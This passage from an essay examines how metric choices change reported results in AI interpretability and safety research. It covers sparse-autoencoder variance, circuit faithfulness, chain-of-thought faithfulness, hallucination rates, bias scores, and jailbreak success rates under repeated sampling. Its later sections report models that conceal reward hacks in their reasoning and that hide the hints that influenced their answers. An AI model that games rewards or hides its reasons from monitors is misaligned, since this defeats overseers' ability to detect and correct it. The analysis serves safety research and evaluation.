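| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% | × 1.43 |

The last column, calculated from his figures, shows why this mistake is fairly harmless within a layer. Leaving the average in adds the same amount to every method's denominator, so all the missed shares shrink by the same factor and the methods' order can't change. The factor differs between layers because the average activation makes up about 22% of the total squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Comparing the layers with the average left in would therefore have understated the difference between them.

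Heimersheim called this a minor correction and the change of formula a major one. Judging by the logs, the missing average seems to account for most or all of the fall in clustering's best score from 90% to 87%. The different formula mattered to the comparison because it made the autoencoders look worse than the formula he was using for clustering would have.

### Whether the per-token version is a bug

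One researcher who replied to Heimersheim thought the per-token version was surely a bug, because the result isn't a fraction of the variance and a token close to the average can bring the denominator near zero. Heimersheim had the impression that people regarded the versions as alternatives to choose between, though he preferred the pooled one. Neither he nor a colleague could think of a natural quantity that the per-token version measures.

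The code was easy to misread because it has a sum in the numerator and another in the denominator, which looks like the pooled formula. Heimersheim pointed out that those sums run over the components of a single vector, and that the code averages over tokens after the division.

The per-token version can still be useful, whatever it is called, because it measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs a typical token relative to that token's distance from the average.

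 Heimersheim was in contact with SAEBench's developers about correcting the code or offering both versions.

He also plotted the two fractions against each other for a set of autoencoders. Within a layer they were roughly proportional, though the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. The fractions would be equal if relative error were unrelated to a token's distance from the average. They weren't, so relative error and distance are related, but the relationship seems to have about the same proportional effect on every autoencoder in a layer.

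Comparisons between autoencoders on the same layer therefore remain largely valid if everyone uses the same formula, but comparisons between layers are less reliable. The evidence also comes from two layers of one small model, so an unusual autoencoder that does especially badly on tokens near the average could still swap ranks with another.

### Mean squared error and the width of the vector

The "mean" in mean squared error can be taken over tokens alone or over both tokens and vector components. The second result equals the first divided by the vector's width. Two developers who compared their autoencoders found that they had both averaged over components, one with vectors 768 numbers wide and the other with vectors 512 wide. For the same total error per token, the wider model's mean squared error would have been a third lower, making it look better.

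The choice can also affect training. Many autoencoders learn by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on feature strengths. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) sums the error over components. If another team divides that error by 512 but copies the same penalty setting, the penalty counts 512 times as much relative to the error, and training will produce a different autoencoder.

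*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) does divide by the width, but it limits the number of active features directly and has no such penalty, so the division only rescales the result.

The two developers also got different results for how well the language model predicted text from the rebuilt activations, but this was due to passage length, not the formula. One tested passages of up to 128 tokens, the length used in training, and the other tested longer ones, on which the GPT-2 autoencoders did much worse. Their results agreed when both used 128 tokens.

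### Loss recovered in published papers

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported loss recovered, the share of the loss increase from a crude replacement that an autoencoder avoids. They used the common zero baseline, which replaces activations with zeros, and published the raw losses. Those losses show how much the baseline depends on which part of the model the autoencoder reconstructs.

The table uses their figures for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, whose normal loss is 2.5426. Attention moves information between tokens, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and the residual stream carries the running total of what earlier layers have computed. The values in the last column are for a hypothetical autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.01 in each place.

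| Activations | Loss when set to zero | Rise from normal | Loss recovered for a rise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.5726 | 0.0300 | 66.7% |
| MLP output | 2.6881 | 0.1455 | 93.1% |
| Residual stream | 19.5891 | 17.0465 | 99.9% |

The same rise in loss lowers the score a lot in the attention output but hardly at all in the residual stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their residual-stream autoencoders tended to score much higher than the others. They suggest that the raw rise in loss may be more informative for such comparisons, and they used it in a later paper.

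The paper also describes the average activation as a better-justified baseline than zero. An autoencoder with almost no active features still gets a positive score with the zero baseline, but would score close to 0% with the average.

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, uses the average activation as its baseline and treats setting all *features* to zero as nearly equivalent. This is reasonable because an autoencoder with no active features still outputs its trainable constant, which is usually near the average. Setting the *activations* to zero removes that constant too. A paper that mentions only a "zero baseline" could mean either a fairly mild replacement or a drastic one.

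Even the average activation can fail as a baseline. At the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, some autoencoders recovered more than 100% of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a difference between the autoencoders' training data and Gemma's own training data, and found that replacing these activations with their average lowered the loss. An average-activation baseline would make the denominator negative there. If the original loss were 3.0 and the baseline 2.9, an autoencoder that raised the loss to 3.1 would score 200%.

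Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that a different baseline would change only the axis labels on their graphs. That is true wherever replacing the activations with the baseline raises the loss. At this site, replacing them with their average lowers the loss, so using that baseline would turn the graph upside down.

Explained variance and loss can also rank autoencoders differently. Poduval and colleagues trained autoencoders on only the part of each layer's activations that a linear formula couldn't predict from an earlier layer. On Pythia-1.4B, these explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on the number of active features, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for standard autoencoders. But when the researchers replaced the activations in four layers at once, rebuilding each from the model's original activations, the new autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better at every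 setting.

When errors could build up from one layer to the next, the standard autoencoders did better with few active features and the new ones did better with many. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the new method roughly halved the rise in loss, even though its explained variance was about four points lower. Poduval and colleagues describe explained variance in words rather than with a formula, so it is unclear which version of the metric produced that gap.

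### How researchers score a circuit

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually measure it by ablating (overwriting) the activations in the rest of the model.

The most studied example is a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit in 2023, measured how strongly the model favored the right name by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. They averaged this difference over all prompts, once with only the circuit intact and once for the full model, and divided the circuit's average by the full model's.

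The circuit scored 87%. A score of 100% means the circuit favors the right name as strongly, on average, as the full model does. A higher score isn't necessarily better, since at 130% the circuit would favor the right name more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain. A negative score means the circuit favors the wrong name.

Miller and colleagues showed how much such a score depends on the procedure. They examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in how finely they divided up the model, whether they overwrote components or the connections between them, what they replaced the original activations with, and which word positions they changed. They also differed in whether they intervened on the circuit or on the rest of the model, and whether they removed information or restored it.

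The last two choices can produce tests that sound equivalent but differ in what they measure. One test runs the model on a normal prompt and overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. Another runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's normal activations. Both are meant to show whether the circuit can reproduce the full model's answer. But in the second test, the restored information can also travel through connections outside the circuit, so the circuit may get credit for what other parts of the model do.

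Miller and colleagues then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit:

| Change | Effect on the score | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher | The intervention |
| Insert activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower | The intervention |
| Overwrite every word position instead of selected ones | Lower | The intervention |
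| Compute the average activation from more prompts | Higher | The intervention |
| Divide within each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher | The formula |
| Score only prompts that name the indirect object second | Higher than for the opposite order | The prompts counted |

Only the last two changes can be applied to stored outputs. The other four require new runs and partly change the question, so two correctly computed scores could differ because they describe different tasks. For example, replacing activations with their average keeps whatever is common to all the prompts, such as the information that a name should come next, and removes what differs between them. Setting activations to zero removes both. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to produce a name, and averages if only the choice of name matters.

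Some choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions but tested it by overwriting whole components. Miller and colleagues argue that a test should match the description. When they ran the matching test, the median score was well over 100%, which is a problem for the original explanation. Other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues believe that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have chosen different connections.

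The effect of inserting another prompt's activations was less certain than the other effects. It was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues overwrote components, but not when they overwrote connections.

Changing the order of averaging turns a ratio of means into a mean of ratios, which is also the difference between two versions of explained variance. Computing a ratio for each prompt also shows how much individual prompts vary. A few scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model had almost no preference between the two names. If the full model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. A ratio of means hides these cases because such prompts add almost nothing to the denominator.

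The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the variation wasn't limited to a few extreme prompts. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average, which would help under either formula.

### When the correct circuit depends on the test

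Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to say which score is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny models that researchers had compiled from short programs rather than trained, so every step of the algorithm is known in advance.

One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention component has a direct connection from the input, which it uses only for each character's position. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing this connection's activations with those from another string changes nothing, and the connection doesn't need to be in the circuit. Replacing them with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection does need to be in the circuit. Both answers are correct, so even complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine whether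 the connection belongs in the circuit.

This affected a 2023 comparison by Conmy and colleagues of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. All three algorithms decided which connections mattered by substituting activations from other inputs, or by approximating that substitution. But Conmy and colleagues graded them against the circuit that is correct when activations are set to zero, which none of them fully recovered.

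Miller and colleagues compared the output of three circuit-finding algorithms with the circuit that is correct under substitution, and all three recovered it perfectly on both compiled models. They had also modified two of the algorithms to work with connections instead of whole components, so the improvement over the published results isn't due only to the choice of reference circuit. Within their own experiment, though, the same search results were perfect when compared with this circuit and imperfect when compared with the other reference circuit.

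### Choosing which categories to compare

Researchers can also change an interpretability score before applying the formula, by choosing which cases to compare. Khaous and Wisniewski (October 2026) measured the effect of this choice in their vowel study of 27 speech representations.

The score compares two rankings of every pair of vowel categories, from closest to farthest. The first ranking uses the distances between the categories' average vectors. The second uses the vowels' acoustic resonances, measured directly from the recordings. A score of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. Because the acoustic measurements don't come from any of the models under test, they provide an outside standard that most interpretability research lacks.

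Pre-trained speech and audio models had an advantage of 0.0545 over simple descriptions of the sound spectrum. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the English vowel categories at each of six sizes. Two analysts who each picked five categories would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 advantage. The number of categories hardly mattered, since going from five to all 28 changed the advantage by only 0.005.

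A sensible analyst wouldn't choose vowels at random, so a repeat of the test used subsets spread about as widely as the vowels of real languages. This removed about a fifth of the variation, but what remained was still twice the size of the effect. Summary statistics of how well a subset covered the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variation, so readers couldn't judge the result unless the paper listed its categories.

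Other choices changed the advantage less, but sometimes enough to matter. In Polish, the simple spectral descriptions beat the pre-trained models by 0.047 with all vowels included. Discarding vowels shorter than a minimum duration could reduce that lead to 0.002. Scoring each pre-trained model by its best layer also favoured these models over the baselines, which had only one layer, and accounted for 46% of the reported margin.

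Rankings, at least those of models, were more stable than the size of the pre-trained models' advantage. The table gives the correlation between the rankings under two versions of each choice, where 1 means the same order. Languages are ranked by the size of that advantage.

| Choice | Ranking of models | Ranking of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum vowel duration, 0 or 100 milliseconds | 0.92 | 0.51 |
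| Method of measuring distance | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Which 14 English categories | 0.93 | |
| Which 5 English categories | 0.54 | |

The duration test covered only eight representations, so its 0.92 is imprecise. The language correlations are also uncertain because there were only fifteen languages. For duration, the 95% interval for the language correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.88, so the two rankings might agree closely or not at all. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that their data can support a ranking of models but not of languages.

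They are confident in the model rankings, but not for small sets of vowels. Without the untrained and out-of-domain controls, which are easy to place near the bottom, the correlation between rankings based on different sets of five categories fell to 0.31. This is partly because five categories form only ten pairs, so the score can change only in steps of about 0.012, and four models tied. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about five vowels each, so even a ranking of models may be unreliable for those languages.

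## Behaviour rates recomputed from the same transcripts

Many safety results are rates of behaviour, which researchers calculate by counting events in transcripts of a model's output. Anyone with the transcripts can recount the events under a different rule. The most detailed recount concerns chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether a model's written reasoning includes what led to its answer. AI developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this reasoning, which works only if the reasoning is faithful.

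### Three counts of the same admissions

Young's 10,276 traces came from 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Young asked each question first without a hint and then with a planted one, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

A sycophancy hint gave the opinion of someone such as a professor, and a consistency hint told the model it had chosen the answer before. The other hints put the answer in data attached to the question (metadata), in the marking scheme (grader), or in information the model should not have had (unethical).

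The phrase search, which gave a rate of 74.4%, looked for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second classifier kept all of those matches and had a panel of three language models vote on the remaining traces, so its rate of 82.6% could not be lower than the phrase search's. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which read every trace and judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

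The table compares the last two classifiers. Its final column adds up the disagreements in both directions.

| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap in points | Cases where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 44% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 49% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 29% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 18% |
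| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 19% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 12.9 | 27% |

For grader hints, the classifiers disagree on 543 of the 2,829 traces, although their overall rates differ by only 2.9 points. The panel alone found an admission in 313 of the 543 and Sonnet alone in 230, so most of the disagreements cancel out in the overall rate. The choice of classifier therefore matters more to someone studying the unfaithful traces, who would get a rather different set from each, than to someone who needs only the overall rate.

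The overall rates are micro averages, so they give the most weight to the hints that changed the most answers. Those are the unethical and grader hints, where the two classifiers' rates are fairly close. Weighting each kind of hint equally lowers the rates to 79.1% and 63.3% and widens the gap from 12.9 to 15.8 percentage points.

The phrase search's 74.4% is less certain than the other two rates. Young breaks all three down by model and by kind of hint. The two breakdowns should give the same overall rate, and they do for the panel and for Sonnet. For the phrase search, the breakdown by model gives about 74% but the breakdown by hint gives about 82%, so one of them must contain a mistake.

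The choice of classifier also reversed a published finding. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young used Sonnet's verdicts on the same cases and reported that sycophancy hints were one of the two kinds that models acknowledged least, at 53.9%. By the panel's count, models acknowledged sycophancy hints most often.

The models' ranking changed too. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel with 98.9% but seventh under Sonnet with 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was still 0.67, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale only moved from second to first and Seed-1.6-Flash came last both times. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is uncertain how stable the ranking is.

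### One metric or two concepts

In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint. Sonnet treated the chemistry as a sign that the model had reached B by itself and that the professor's suggestion was incidental, so it counted the hint as unacknowledged. Young calls the first standard *mention* and the second *dependence*, and considers both defensible.

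Both seem useful. The model switched to B only after seeing the hint, so reasoning that presents B as an independent conclusion is probably misleading, and someone who wants true explanations should mark it as unfaithful. But someone reading the trace for signs of outside influence would have seen the sentence about the professor, so the trace was adequate for that purpose.

Young concludes that faithfulness is a family of concepts and that the gaps between classifiers are not measurement error. I think the sycophancy results support this well and the other results less so. If Sonnet were applying the panel's standard plus further requirements, it would almost never accept a trace that the panel rejected. The results for sycophancy hints are close to this, with 883 traces accepted only by the panel and 2 accepted only by Sonnet.

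For metadata hints, however, the panel accepted 151 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 297 that the panel rejected. In one example, the model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format". No search pattern matched, but Sonnet classified the phrase as a reference to the metadata. The classifiers differed there on what counts as a mention, so a second concept doesn't explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreements could be errors by either classifier, and Young had no human labels to check them against.

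Researchers also have to decide which text to search. Many models write long private thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. In Young's companion study, a keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint about 87.5% of the time in the thinking and 28.6% of the time in the answer. Young takes this as evidence that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that short answers leave most things out. In either case, 28.6% is the relevant figure for someone who can read only the answer.

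### DeepSeek-R1's 39%

Young opens by asking whether DeepSeek-R1 is 39% faithful or 95%. The 39% comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who established the hint categories that Young used. Young's panel rated the same model 94.8% faithful, and Sonnet rated it 74.8%.

Young warns against presenting the range from 39% to 95% as one model's score under different formulas, because the earlier study used different prompts, a different version of the model and a different classifier. Only the difference between 94.8% and 74.8%, 20 points of the 56-point spread, comes from recounting the same transcripts. The other 36 points separate two classifiers that both used a version of Sonnet, so the difference between keyword searches and language-model judges can't explain them.

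The mix of hints could account for some of the rest. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* ties the 39% to sycophancy hints at one point, whereas Young's companion paper describes it as covering six kinds of hint. Sonnet's rates across Young's models ranged from 35.5% for consistency hints to 79.4% for unethical ones, so a study with more consistency hints would report a lower figure for the same model and judge.

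### Correcting for a favourite letter

An older approach ignores what the reasoning says and tests whether the model needed it. Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023 to ask each multiple-choice question twice, with and without written reasoning, and to count how often the answer stayed the same:

unfaithfulness = questions with the same answer both times / all questions

The argument is that if the answer never changes, the model would have given it anyway and the reasoning is an afterthought. Lanham and colleagues tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and found the lowest unfaithfulness at 13 billion, with higher values for both smaller and larger models. They suggested that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

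Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, noticed that a weak model can give the same answer twice for a much less interesting reason. If it doesn't know the answer and tends to pick A, it will pick A with or without reasoning. (One of the eight benchmarks in the study, TruthfulQA, always has A as the right answer, which doesn't help.) They measured this habit by shuffling the answer options, asking again without reasoning, and counting how often the model chose the same letter. Then they divided by it:

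corrected unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / share of questions with the same letter after shuffling

Two invented models show what the division does on four-option questions. Each model gives the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time.

| | Same answer both times | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model that favours one letter | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
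| Strong model that follows the right option | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |

The strong model chooses the right option in its new position, which has the same letter as before only a quarter of the time. The corrected score is no longer a percentage. A value of 1 means the answers agree no more often than would be expected from the letter habit alone.

Bentham and colleagues applied both formulas to three families of openly available models. Under the original formula, the smallest Pythia models had high unfaithfulness, and the family's results formed a V similar to the one from 2023, but with the low point at 1 billion parameters. The correction made the V much shallower. In the Llama 2 family, unfaithfulness rose with size under both formulas, so the correction did not remove that part of the 2023 finding.

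The paper describes unfaithfulness as dropping for the weaker models. The printed formula divides the score by a share of at most 1, which can never lower it, so the weaker models' unfaithfulness can drop only relative to that of stronger models.

The correction also exposed a bigger problem, which is that the corrected score closely tracks accuracy. In a linear fit, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score (an R² of 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the corrected score. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so close to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness. They don't accept that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful.

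The example above suggests why the correlation appeared. Models that don't know the answers score about 1 after the correction, whether they guess by habit or at random, because their answers with and without reasoning match no more often than their answers before and after shuffling. A model scores much higher only if it keeps choosing the same option by its content, which models that know the answers do most reliably. The relationship didn't show in the original scores because weak models that habitually chose the same letter scored high too.

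Capable models might indeed write reasoning they don't need. They may have absorbed the relevant steps in training, as Bentham and colleagues suggest, and use them without writing them down. But a model that can answer without its written reasoning may still describe its reasons correctly, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can honestly explain why.

In later work, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found the opposite pattern in 1,303 traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. People judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful, against 14% of those with right answers. Bentham and colleagues' corrected score, by contrast, is higher for models that are more often right. One result compares individual traces and the other compares models, so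 they don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how both could measure the same property.

Angdembay and colleagues also tested a score related to the 2023 one, which removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes, on the theory that faithful reasoning should affect the answer more. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace picked at random, this score ranks them correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Assuming that wrong answers have unfaithful reasoning gets 70%, and having a language model read the traces gets 77%. The score does worse than chance plausibly because a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step.

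The 69% figure depended on reading the label codes correctly. The dataset's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so an analyst who trusted it would have reported that 69% of unfaithful traces led to right answers, when they actually led to wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues caught the swap by checking the codes against the stored answers, and the maintainers have since corrected the documentation.

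Measures of reliance can also disagree with each other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One measure of reliance, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, ranked the models in the same order. Another, based on how far the answer probabilities move when the model can't draw on its reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order.

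Jia and colleagues treat the second result as a fault in that measure. They may be right, and they give separate evidence that a related measure works poorly when a model's confidence in its answer is very high. But choosing a measure of reliance by how well it matches acknowledgement assumes that reliance and acknowledgement are correlated, which is part of what is in dispute.

### Three denominators for hallucination

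A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. On a test where models may decline to answer, a "hallucination rate" could be the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, by questions attempted, or by questions not answered correctly.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives enough detail to compute all three for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%.

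| Denominator | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% | 2.9 |
| Questions attempted | 54% | 76% | 1.4 |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | 3.0 |

The newer model does better on all three, but its advantage looks much smaller if you count only attempted questions. It answered fewer than half of the questions, and when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. Other models also differ in how often they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o.

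The third denominator is the official one in Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and the formula is:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the 81% is the share of the remaining 61% that it answered wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. The share of attempted questions it got wrong depends on how many answers were partially correct, but it can't exceed 56%.

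The same conversion works for other models in the paper. The 49% figure for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from its accuracy and its score on the benchmark's main index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
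| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

The order is the same in the last two columns, but the range shrinks from 55 points to 27. Claude 4.5 Haiku lacked the right answer far more often than the others, so its low rate applies to many more questions.

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate in words as the share of questions a model attempted, out of those it didn't answer correctly. Taken literally, this would count partially correct answers as hallucinations, but the formula includes them only in the denominator. If a model gets 40 questions right, 6 partly right and 30 wrong, and skips 24, the formula gives 30/60, or 50%, and the wording gives 36/60, or 60%. A team that rebuilt the metric from the wording instead of the formula could get a different score even if its code were correct.

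### Incoherent answers and the BBQ factor

Similarly, studies of emergent misalignment can divide the number of misaligned coherent answers by the number of coherent answers, as Domingues and colleagues do, or by the number of all answers. The second rate equals the first multiplied by the share of answers that are coherent. Suppose models A and B each give 200 answers. Model A gives 120 coherent answers, 18 of which are misaligned, so its rate is 15% under the first rule and 9% under the second. Model B's answers are all coherent and 24 are misaligned, so its rate is 12% under both. Model A therefore has a higher rate than model B under the first rule but a lower one under the second.

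Neither rule shows how many of model A's 80 garbled answers would have been misaligned if training had left it able to write properly. The rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none were, to 49%, if all were. If gibberish is harmless for the purpose at hand, 9% is the right answer. If the question is what the model is disposed to do, neither rule's rate answers it, but publishing the share of incoherent answers next to the rate at least shows how much is missing.

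The bias score in BBQ, a question-answering test for social stereotypes, contains a denominator that is harder to spot. BBQ's ambiguous questions describe two people and give no grounds for choosing between them, so the right answer is "unknown". The basic score looks only at answers that choose someone:

basic score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that choose a person) − 1

BBQ's bias score is 1 if all the answers that choose a person follow the stereotype, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies this score by one minus accuracy, so a model that seldom chooses anyone scores near zero.

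Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype on 9 and goes against it on 1. Its basic score is 0.80, which falls to 0.08 with the accuracy factor. Another model answers "unknown" to 40, follows the stereotype on 39 and goes against it on 21. Its basic score is 0.30, which falls to 0.18 with the factor. The first model therefore scores as more biased than the second without the factor and less biased with it.

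The factor sounds like a penalty for mistakes, but on these questions it only changes the denominator. Every answer that chooses a person is wrong, so one minus accuracy is the share of questions on which the model chose someone. Multiplying by it gives:

(stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) / all ambiguous questions

For the first model, that is (9 − 1)/100, or 0.08. The basic score measures how lopsided a model's guesses are, while the adjusted score also accounts for how often users receive a guess. A model can therefore improve its adjusted score just by saying "unknown" more often, even if its guesses remain just as lopsided.

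### What Google's shortcut figures imply about the total

In October 2026, Google published figures on reward hacks that a model didn't mention, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a reward hack, a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The figures don't have a common denominator, although they look as though they describe one set of events. They come from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal had put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

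The short version is that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% while the silent share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the underlying passage, which is more specific and includes a third number:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% in relative terms |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% in relative terms |
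| Hacks the model didn't mention, as a share of all hacks | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Only the last row uses the number of reward hacks as its denominator. The first row measures word frequency, which could fall if a model discussed each hack more briefly. The second measures features of the solutions, and one hack may show several of these features or none.

The three figures contradict each other if they all describe counts of hacks. Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks, 112 silent and 888 openly discussed. If the number openly discussed fell by 61%, 346 would remain. These would make up 63.6% of the final total, so that total would be about 544, a fall of 46%. If the total instead rose by 26%, it would be 1,260, with 459 silent and 801 openly discussed, and the number openly discussed would have fallen by only 10%. At least one of the two percentages therefore isn't a change in the number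 of hacks.

The silent hacks' share of all hacks grew to 3.25 times its original size, so their number must have risen unless the total fell by more than 69%. Such a fall is very hard to believe, because hack-like features became more common. The total probably rose as well, but this assumes that the 26% is a fair proxy for the number of hacks. These figures cover only hacks that Google could identify, so a shortcut that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

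After Google hid the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout a similar training run. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, therefore probably led the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts in the earlier run.

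## Attack success rates in controlled reruns

Researchers have to rerun a model, rather than recount stored transcripts, to find out what would have happened if they had asked it more often. The most informative reruns test jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack method to each one, and use a judge to decide which responses count as successes.

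Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack success rate is usually the share of goals (the original requests) on which an attack succeeds, not the share of attempts that work. If an attacker tries 100 goals ten times each and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them, the attack success rate is 60%, though only 6% of the attempts worked.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the rate for automated security scanners as the share of attempts that succeed, which would be 6% in this example. More specific labels can also be ambiguous. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a "Top-1" rate counts a goal as achieved if any variant of the attack succeeds on it. In another, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single variant that does best across all the goals. If one variant works on half the goals and a second works on the other half, the first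 definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### One attempt against 392

The most striking mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. In that paper, a new attack on the model Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.89, while an established one scored 0.31.

The new attack collected 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack got one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt is usually enough to produce at least one success, so the gap between success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 is very weak evidence about which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts too, using the variants it generates along the way.

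They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of the extra attempts. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies how randomly the model picks its words. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. This let them calculate a single-attempt rate and a best-of-49 rate for each setting.

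The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random sampling settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random, because randomness spread the successes over more requests, even though many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt. The rerun partly contradicts the 2023 paper's claim that some settings made models more vulnerable on a single attempt.

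### Repeating the plain request

If much of an attack's success comes from the number of attempts, an attacker could do well by just repeating the original request. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal for each method but only one for the baseline, the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88.

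Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got a success rate of 0.83. Many of the published methods had scored below 0.6 on this model. The best method's 0.88 isn't exactly comparable because the two teams used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. The best method may still add something, but most of its lead over the published baseline could come from having 50 attempts instead of one.

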